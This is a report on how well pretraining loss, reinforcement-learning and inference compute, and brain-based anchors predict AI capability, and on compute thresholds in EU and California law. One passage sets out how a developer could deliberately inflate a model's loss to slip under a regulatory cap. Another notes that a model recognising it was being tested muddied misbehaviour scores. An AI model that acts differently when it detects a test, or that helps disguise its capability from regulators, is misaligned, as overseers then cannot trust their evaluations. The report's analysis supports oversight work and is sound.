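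### Equal losses, unequal scores

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. He welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and shared the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, partly because reinforcement learning can make a base model much more capable without changing its loss.

Kaplan supports this with several models that have similar losses but very different scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The last column of the table gives Epoch AI's own scores from late 2025 as a check.

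| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 133 | 134 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 (138–143) |

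GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in score, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose these examples to make a point, but Epoch's scores put the models in the same order. The interval for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes the June version's 130, so the improvement between those two may not be real. The improvement from the June version to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well outside the margin of error, as is o3's lead over GPT-4.5.

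The seven models in the table provide less evidence than seven unrelated models would. The three Claude models probably share a base model or have closely related ones, and so may GPT-4o, o1 and o3. In that case, the examples show how much developers improved two base models when they first used large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. They can't show how often loss misranks models that had similar further training.

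Loss does better in comparisons of that kind. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher, although it is also newer. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models could do more tasks without a chain of thought as their losses fell, which Kaplan accepts. Recent Claude models fit the pattern as well:

| Claude model (2026) | Loss | Anthropic's index |
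|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only one neighbouring pair is out of order, Opus 5.5 and the unreleased model from August. But sorting the models by date would order them about as well, so some of the agreement may come from improvements in later stages of training over the same months.

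### A close fit that drifts

Ivanov's study, published on 30 November 2026, separates loss from date with a larger set of models. It covers 19 reasoning models whose developers have released the parameters. (Such models are called "open-weight".) They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the losses of their base models on text from after every model's training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokens. The fitted formula was

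ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

where a and b are constants and "years" refers to the finished model's release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. It also implies that at a fixed loss, capability rises by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

The fit is close despite the steady drift, partly because the formula includes that drift. For two models with the same loss, released 18 months apart, the formula predicts a score about 10 points higher for the later one. If its actual score is 10 points higher, the fit is perfect. Loss alone would give the same prediction for both. The 90% therefore reflects both loss and date, and doesn't show how well loss alone would predict scores.

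The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period. Capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as this open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). The rest of the frontier's improvement coincided with falling loss. The result was nearly the same across different kinds of test text, though restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change it more.

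Ivanov concludes that if the result carries over to the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that it does. A cap would push developers to put more effort into post-training and inference compute, and capability at a fixed loss might then rise faster than it has so far. On the other hand, it might rise more slowly for frontier companies, because some open-weight models learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, and frontier companies have no stronger models to learn from.

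### Which ability arrives at which loss

Even if loss tracked overall capability closely, a forecaster would still want to know what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's chart, which was that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it; people matched abilities to losses only after the models existed.

This is a weakness in Pachocki's historical evidence. Developers can forecast the loss of their next model well, but they can't use a forecast of 0.70 to predict its ability at research mathematics or hacking unless they know which abilities come with that loss. Pachocki's own forecast for the range from 0.70 to 0.68 uses the word "transformative" and doesn't name an ability. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, so the forecast may soon be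 tested, but "transformative" is vague enough that people could disagree about the result.

Part of the difficulty may be that a smooth loss curve doesn't show which skills a model has learned. The loss averages over a huge number of skills, so it can fall steadily even if each skill improves suddenly. If mastering one skill lowers the average by 0.0002, a drop of 0.01 could come from any fifty skills. Those fifty might include a dangerous one, or all concern the layout of computer code.

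### Raising the loss on purpose

Under a limit on loss, a developer would benefit from a worse score, which is easy to get. Ivanov, like Larsen and colleagues, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite on any text with such a token, but it could be as capable as any other model.

A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in every thousand belongs to some unimportant class, and the developer trains the model to give such tokens a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Each of these tokens has a loss of about 69 nats, which raises the average loss by 0.069. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to 0.83, but the model would remain almost as useful. The increase would hide more than five months of OpenAI's progress at the 2026 pace.

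A developer could distort the loss without such deliberate planning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that the loss depends on ordinary choices, such as how training slows down towards the end, whether the model also trains on other objectives, and whether the format of the test matches that of the training text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company under a limit would have little reason to make choices that keep the loss accurate. To get a low score on a capability index, by contrast, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. A developer could also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where a limit on pretraining wouldn't count it.

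Kaplan suspects that such a shift would also make models less safe. Anthropic put four models through further training at about the same time and scored their misbehaviour in automated tests. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested.

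Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, as one measure among several. They would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain suspicious models to bring out hidden abilities. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks, but admit that it may be unclear what counts as a trick. For example, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once because that makes better models, and their next-token loss would then no longer measure what it did before.

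## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and at the time of use

Two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability, partly because developers and users spend more compute after pretraining. Pretraining compute improves the model's prediction of text in general, while reinforcement learning compute makes the model more likely to work in ways that succeeded on practice tasks. Compute at the time of use lets the model do more work on one task but does not help it with the next.

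### Learning from marks

In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers start from a pretrained model because an untrained one would almost never write correct code by chance.

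Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and get a single pass-or-fail grade, which carries at most one bit of information. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But the grade shows whether the whole task succeeded, which is closer to what users care about than predicting the next word of a web page.

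Small amounts of reinforcement learning have coincided with large gains in benchmark scores. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built o1, its first reasoning model, on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. In Epoch AI's comparison of the two models, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on MATH Level 5, up from 50%. Some of these gains came from longer reasoning at the time of use.

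### From one per cent to parity

When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Compute for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a developer who starts by spending 1% as much compute on reasoning training as on pretraining would spend equal amounts on both in six to ten months. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that xAI had already reached that point.

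Figures for individual models are rough. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) gives 3.75%, based on the 100,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported.

Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute while its share is small. Increasing it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by only 9%, but once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord therefore argued in October 2025 that the period of scaling reinforcement learning with little added compute was nearly over. Time horizons have kept rising quickly since then, but this doesn't yet refute him, because he says in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026.

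### Returns to reinforcement learning

Ord estimated the returns to compute from charts that OpenAI published for o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times the inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 0.7 for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute and 1.4 for each tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 shows a similar slope for reinforcement learning, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

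Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites a study in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. Ord's ratio may therefore describe OpenAI's early methods on one kind of test rather than reinforcement learning in general. The ratio also can't apply to tasks that a model can do only after reinforcement learning, however much inference compute it uses. Epoch gives many of METR's tasks as examples.

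Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study these returns. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is performance, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting performance and A is the ceiling. The model has made half the possible gain when C equals C_mid, and B sets the steepness. Against the logarithm of compute, the middle of this curve is almost straight, so a developer who has seen only that part can't tell how near the ceiling is.

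Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning, even over this short range.

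The gains also don't always spread to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. One can therefore infer little about general capability from a FLOP count for reinforcement learning without also knowing the training tasks and the starting model.

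Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how the starting model affects reinforcement learning. They used chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained small models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding them only when every move was right. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those that had seen more games also improved faster. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Longer pretraining brought similar benefits to a language model trained on mathematics. Two developers using the same total FLOP could therefore get quite different results, depending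 on how they divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### One attempt or a thousand

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. They can investigate this by comparing pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt, with pass@N, the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

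Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt. It solves about 1% of them on the first attempt and practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 60% on two-thirds of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The new model solves about 40% of the problems on the first attempt, but it can never solve more than two-thirds of them, however many attempts it makes.

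Cheng and colleagues most often found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. One exception was BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, where reinforcement learning raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In the chess experiments, pass@1 kept rising with more reinforcement learning, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

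Cheng and colleagues also found that the average number of different methods Qwen used per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though more samples from the base model might have included it. Their theory shows that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts by using rare methods more often, without learning new ones.

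The base model's higher pass@1024 helps achieve a goal only if there is a way to pick out a correct answer from the 1,024 attempts. A programmer with a full set of tests may be able to do this, but a patient asking for medical advice can't and would be better off with the model that is usually right the first time.

### Ways to spend compute on a task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer. Another way is to make many attempts and select one, which works well when software can check the answers. According to a review of capability metrics by METR (2026), the programming system AlphaCode solved almost no problems with one attempt each, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. Without a reliable checker, one can take the most common answer or ask another model to choose, but additional attempts stop helping after several hundred.

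Many systems combine the two. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say the defining theme of the 2025 competition was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single task.

Developers can also divide the work among a team of agents. In Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, one model plays a game and can have another agent build a working model of the game's rules. Teams may become more useful once a single agent has written more than fits in its context window. Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol can hold a million tokens, after which it has to work from a summary of its earlier reasoning. Ten agents using 900,000 tokens each would stay under that limit, but they would have to send one another summaries, which would also lose detail.

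In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gains from larger inference budgets. They gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than usual and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The last column of the table converts the average gains to a common scale.

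| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per task | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
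| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench gain looks small only because the budget grew by just over a third. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed with 625 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

These gains are probably larger than users would see. A model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later submitted a different one, so the measured curves could never fall. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. In half the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

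### Capability as a curve

If the score depends on the budget, a single number can't fully describe a model's capability. METR's review treats capability as a function s(x), the score a model reaches after spending x. An evaluator can report the score at a fixed cost, the cost of a fixed score, or how quickly the score rises with spending, and these measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose model A scores 30% at $1 per task and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending, while model B scores 20% at $1 and gains 20 points with each tenfold increase. A scores higher at $1, they are level at $10, and B is 10 points ahead at $100. Reaching 60% costs $1,000 per task with A and $100 with B.

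The performance curves of real models also cross. Using METR's data, Ord finds in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 when all three have few tokens, but that the later models achieve much more when they have many.

Ord's dollar figures can also be used to compare GPT-5 with a human software engineer who costs $120 an hour. He estimates that GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks, or roughly $10 a task. On two-hour tasks, it costs $120 per hour, or $240 a task.

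| Budget per task | Task length GPT-5 completes half the time | Human work the same money buys |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| $240 | 2 hours | 2 hours |

Spending 24 times as much on GPT-5 increased the length of the tasks it could complete by less than three times. The model was more cost-effective than the human only below $240, because its curve was flattening while the human's continued in a straight line. METR's review calls such a crossing point the "expenditure horizon".

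The true crossing point was probably higher. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, and Ord suspects these estimates were several times too high. If the budget is also a limit on each task, many successful runs will cost less than the limit, so dividing the budget by the task length overstates the usual cost.

Time horizons also depend on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that frontier models completed cybersecurity tasks roughly 2 hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks roughly 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at that budget. AISI says that until recently, extra budget rarely changed the results because many models soon got stuck. Tests with small fixed budgets may therefore have become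 more misleading as models improved.

AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Some of the increase in inference compute therefore reflects longer tasks, which would also cost more with human workers. Higher compute use per task doesn't necessarily mean that agents are getting less efficient.

### Score and cost per task

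In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index and the smaller Muse Ember 36. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task, so it scored about 41 times as many points per dollar. Like definitions of intelligence that divide achievement by resources, this ratio doesn't show whether the cheaper system can do a given task.

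METR's review describes a more useful figure, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. On a task that Wonder completes half the time, Ember is cheaper per success if it succeeds more than 1% of the time. This assumes that failed attempts do no harm and that the user can recognise a success. If Ember can't do the task, its cost per success is infinite.

ARC Prize tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, and its leaderboards show both score and cost. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as models think for longer. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a listed cost of $0.20 per puzzle. In July 2026, Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3 for $2,986. These results don't show how much it costs to go from 24% to 100%, because they come from different tests and Tycho's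 makers could study the public games beforehand.

A given level of ability also gets cheaper with time. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch's very rough estimate is that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The same chips can also do more over time. Epoch AI reports that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

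### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's of 10²⁶ both apply to training compute. They exclude a customer's token budget, although a larger budget increased the cybersecurity horizon about sevenfold without further training. Tools such as web search and programming environments also increase a model's abilities without counting toward either threshold.

Adding up training compute causes a different problem, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and a tenth as much for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁴. Another uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ for pretraining alone. Only the second model crosses the EU's threshold, but judging by the comparison between GPT-4o and o1, the first may well be much better at science and mathematics.

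Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Epoch AI similarly argues that regulators could account for more efficient pretraining by updating the threshold from time to time, but that this may not be enough when the ways of turning compute into ability keep changing.

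In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of ability. Such a filter has to be easy to apply and available early. Epoch grants that training compute has these advantages, since developers roughly plan it before they begin, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies.

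This defence works better against false alarms than against misses. A later evaluation can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but a dangerous model that stays below it may never get that evaluation. Reinforcement learning and inference compute mainly cause misses, because they add ability with little or no increase in the compute total that the law counts. This already seems to be a practical problem for California's threshold, since the Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A lower threshold would miss fewer models but require regulators to examine more.

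The laws allow some correction. Under the EU's Act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the most heavily regulated class, and the European Commission can use other grounds to place a model below the threshold in that class. California's law counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards the total, and requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

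How much the shift to inference compute weakens such rules depends partly on how developers use that compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes using it to serve customers from using it inside a laboratory to train better models. If an ability requires a lot of compute for every task, someone who downloads the model's parameters still needs many chips to use that ability fully. If a laboratory instead uses the compute to produce training data for its next model, that model may have the same ability while using much less compute per task.

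Evaluators who examine a model after it crosses a threshold also have to choose a token budget. AISI now tests at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. In its tests on "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. Every model would therefore have failed an evaluation capped at 10 million.

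## Brain size, neuron counts and forecasts from the brain's computing power

The evidence so far comes from machines whose makers share methods and watch the same benchmarks. Brains vary enormously in size and nobody designed them, so they offer a separate test of whether more resources bring more ability. Several well-known forecasts of when AI will match people also start from an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

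### Brain volume and test scores in people

The first published study to compare brain size on scans with intelligence, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, point out that the correlation has shrunk as samples have grown. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.24. Published results averaged 0.30 and unpublished results 0.17, so the published results overstated the link.

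Nave and colleagues tested 13,608 British adults, about 70% more people than all the earlier samples combined. They registered their analysis in advance and adjusted for sex, age, height, socioeconomic status and ancestry. The correlation between brain size and scores on a short reasoning test was 0.19.

The square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores associated with brain volume, is 26% for the 40 students, 6% for the combined studies and under 4% for the British sample. With a correlation of 0.19, the larger-brained of two people picked at random would have the higher score about 56% of the time. Short tests measure intelligence rather noisily, which lowers the correlation. With the best tests, estimates reach about 0.39, or 15% of the variation.

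The University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* adds that men have larger brains than women on average but do no better on IQ tests overall. People with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average. Pietschnig concludes that the brain's structure matters more than its size.

A weak correlation among people doesn't rule out a strong effect of size, because the standard deviation of adult human brain volume is only about a tenth of the average. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found for AI models, 10% more training compute would raise a score of 50% to about 51%, which would be similarly hard to detect.

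### Elephants, whales and crows

Species cover a much wider range, but ranking them by total brain mass works badly. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and a sperm whale's about five times as much. Dividing by body weight doesn't help, since a mouse's brain is roughly as large a share of its body weight as a human's.

One reason is that brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension, staining the cell nuclei and counting them in samples under a microscope. She and her colleagues found that rodent species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, while neuron size hardly changes with brain size in primates. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about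 11 times as heavy.

The table gives approximate neuron counts from this work for the cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception and planning, or for the corresponding region in birds.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex or its bird equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 1.7 billion |
| Capybara (a large rodent) | 76 g | 0.3 billion |
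| Blue-and-yellow macaw (a parrot) | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |

The elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Counting only cortical neurons puts humans well ahead of elephants. It also makes the birds less puzzling, since a macaw has slightly more neurons in its equivalent of the cortex than a monkey with a brain four times as heavy has in its cortex.

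In 2014, researchers who counted cells in slices of brain estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel expects whales to have far fewer, judging from their hoofed relatives. If the higher count is right, either the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to ability or people underestimate what whales can do.

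Animal tests, like benchmarks, can be too easy to show differences in ability. In one common task, an animal has to reach food inside a transparent tube by going round to the open end rather than reaching straight for it and hitting the side. Across 36 species, total brain volume was the best predictor of success. Other researchers later found that ravens did as well as chimpanzees, even though ravens' brains are less than a twentieth of the size. Ravens also have several times fewer cortical neurons, so neuron counts would not have predicted a tie either. The task may be too easy to separate the two species.

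The number of cortical neurons is still a better guide to intelligence than brain mass. But some of that success comes from hindsight, because researchers already knew which animals seemed clever when they chose which part of the brain to count neurons in.

### From the retina to a date

The classic forecast from the brain's computing power has three premises: the brain performs some number of operations a second, a machine that performs as many could do what a brain does, and computers get cheaper at a steady rate. Together, these premises give the year when such a machine becomes affordable.

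Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, obtained the first number from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points, and detects edges and motion at each point. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

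The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run 10¹⁴ instructions a second to match the brain. He expected computers that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

As a check, Moravec noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had matched Garry Kasparov with about a thirtieth of the computing power he had estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But a tenth or a hundredth might have sounded just as plausible, so this check is weak.

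The second premise depends on software as well as hardware. Moravec argued that slow hardware had held back AI software. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used machines that ran about a million instructions a second throughout that period. When they got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to recognise speech and drive across the country. He also expected training to run on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines that would later use the results.

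Even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power can shift the forecast date by less than a decade. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) cites an estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that was 200 times Moravec's. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, using Kurzweil's estimate would delay Moravec's forecast by less than eight years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also used estimates of the brain's processing power, to make a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

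### Enough computation, given the software

Carlsmith examined the first premise for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

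The energy needed to erase information sets a rough ceiling on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a brain running on about 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Relating erased bits to FLOP takes further assumptions, but Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would require more than 10²¹ FLOP a second, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He was less impressed by Moravec's method, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

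"Enough" here means enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second in 2020, about 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Modern AI developers create their software by training it, which can take far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and 10¹⁰ to classify a picture.

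### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore forecast training compute instead of running speed. Her 2020 report asked when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods from several comparisons with biology, or anchors. The figures below come from a summary by Epoch AI.

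| Anchor | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation by one human brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Computation by all nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
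| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra raised the lifetime figure to 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolutionary anchor, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

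The three brain-sized networks differ in how long it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. Each piece of feedback requires far more computation when a task takes a month than when it takes a second. Cotra let this time range from one second to a billion seconds and considered it the largest source of uncertainty.

She then assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years as methods improved, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

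### The argument from 20 watts

Yudkowsky rejected forecasting AI from the brain's computing power. A brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match people once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. In his view, they use computation just as differently. The compute needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building minds, and the brain provides almost no information about that.

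He also expected a well-designed machine to need fewer operations than a brain. A neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain relies on billions of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. It can also do parallel work by taking the pieces in turn, but many slow parts working at once can't always reproduce a long sequence of steps.

DeepSeek V3, a current model, gives some support to the idea that equal ability doesn't require equal computation. It uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. At five tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, that is less than 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second, under a two-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The model answers most questions on a demanding academic exam. But a brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning for decades, so the comparison covers only part of what the brain's computation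 does.

Another objection is historical. In 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explains that researchers had no standard way to get better results by putting far more compute into one model. Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress seemed to him to imply that pre-transformer methods could match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his doubts, since even small transformers reduced the compute needed by much more than a factor of two.

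Defenders of Cotra's method reply that capability has risen steadily with compute, whereas nobody has found a similar relationship between capability and power consumption, apart from the effect of the computation it powers. They also treat the forecast as a rough upper limit. If a brute-force method would work with 10³⁵ FLOP, somebody can use that method or a cheaper one once that much compute is affordable. This argument doesn't require brains and machines to work alike.

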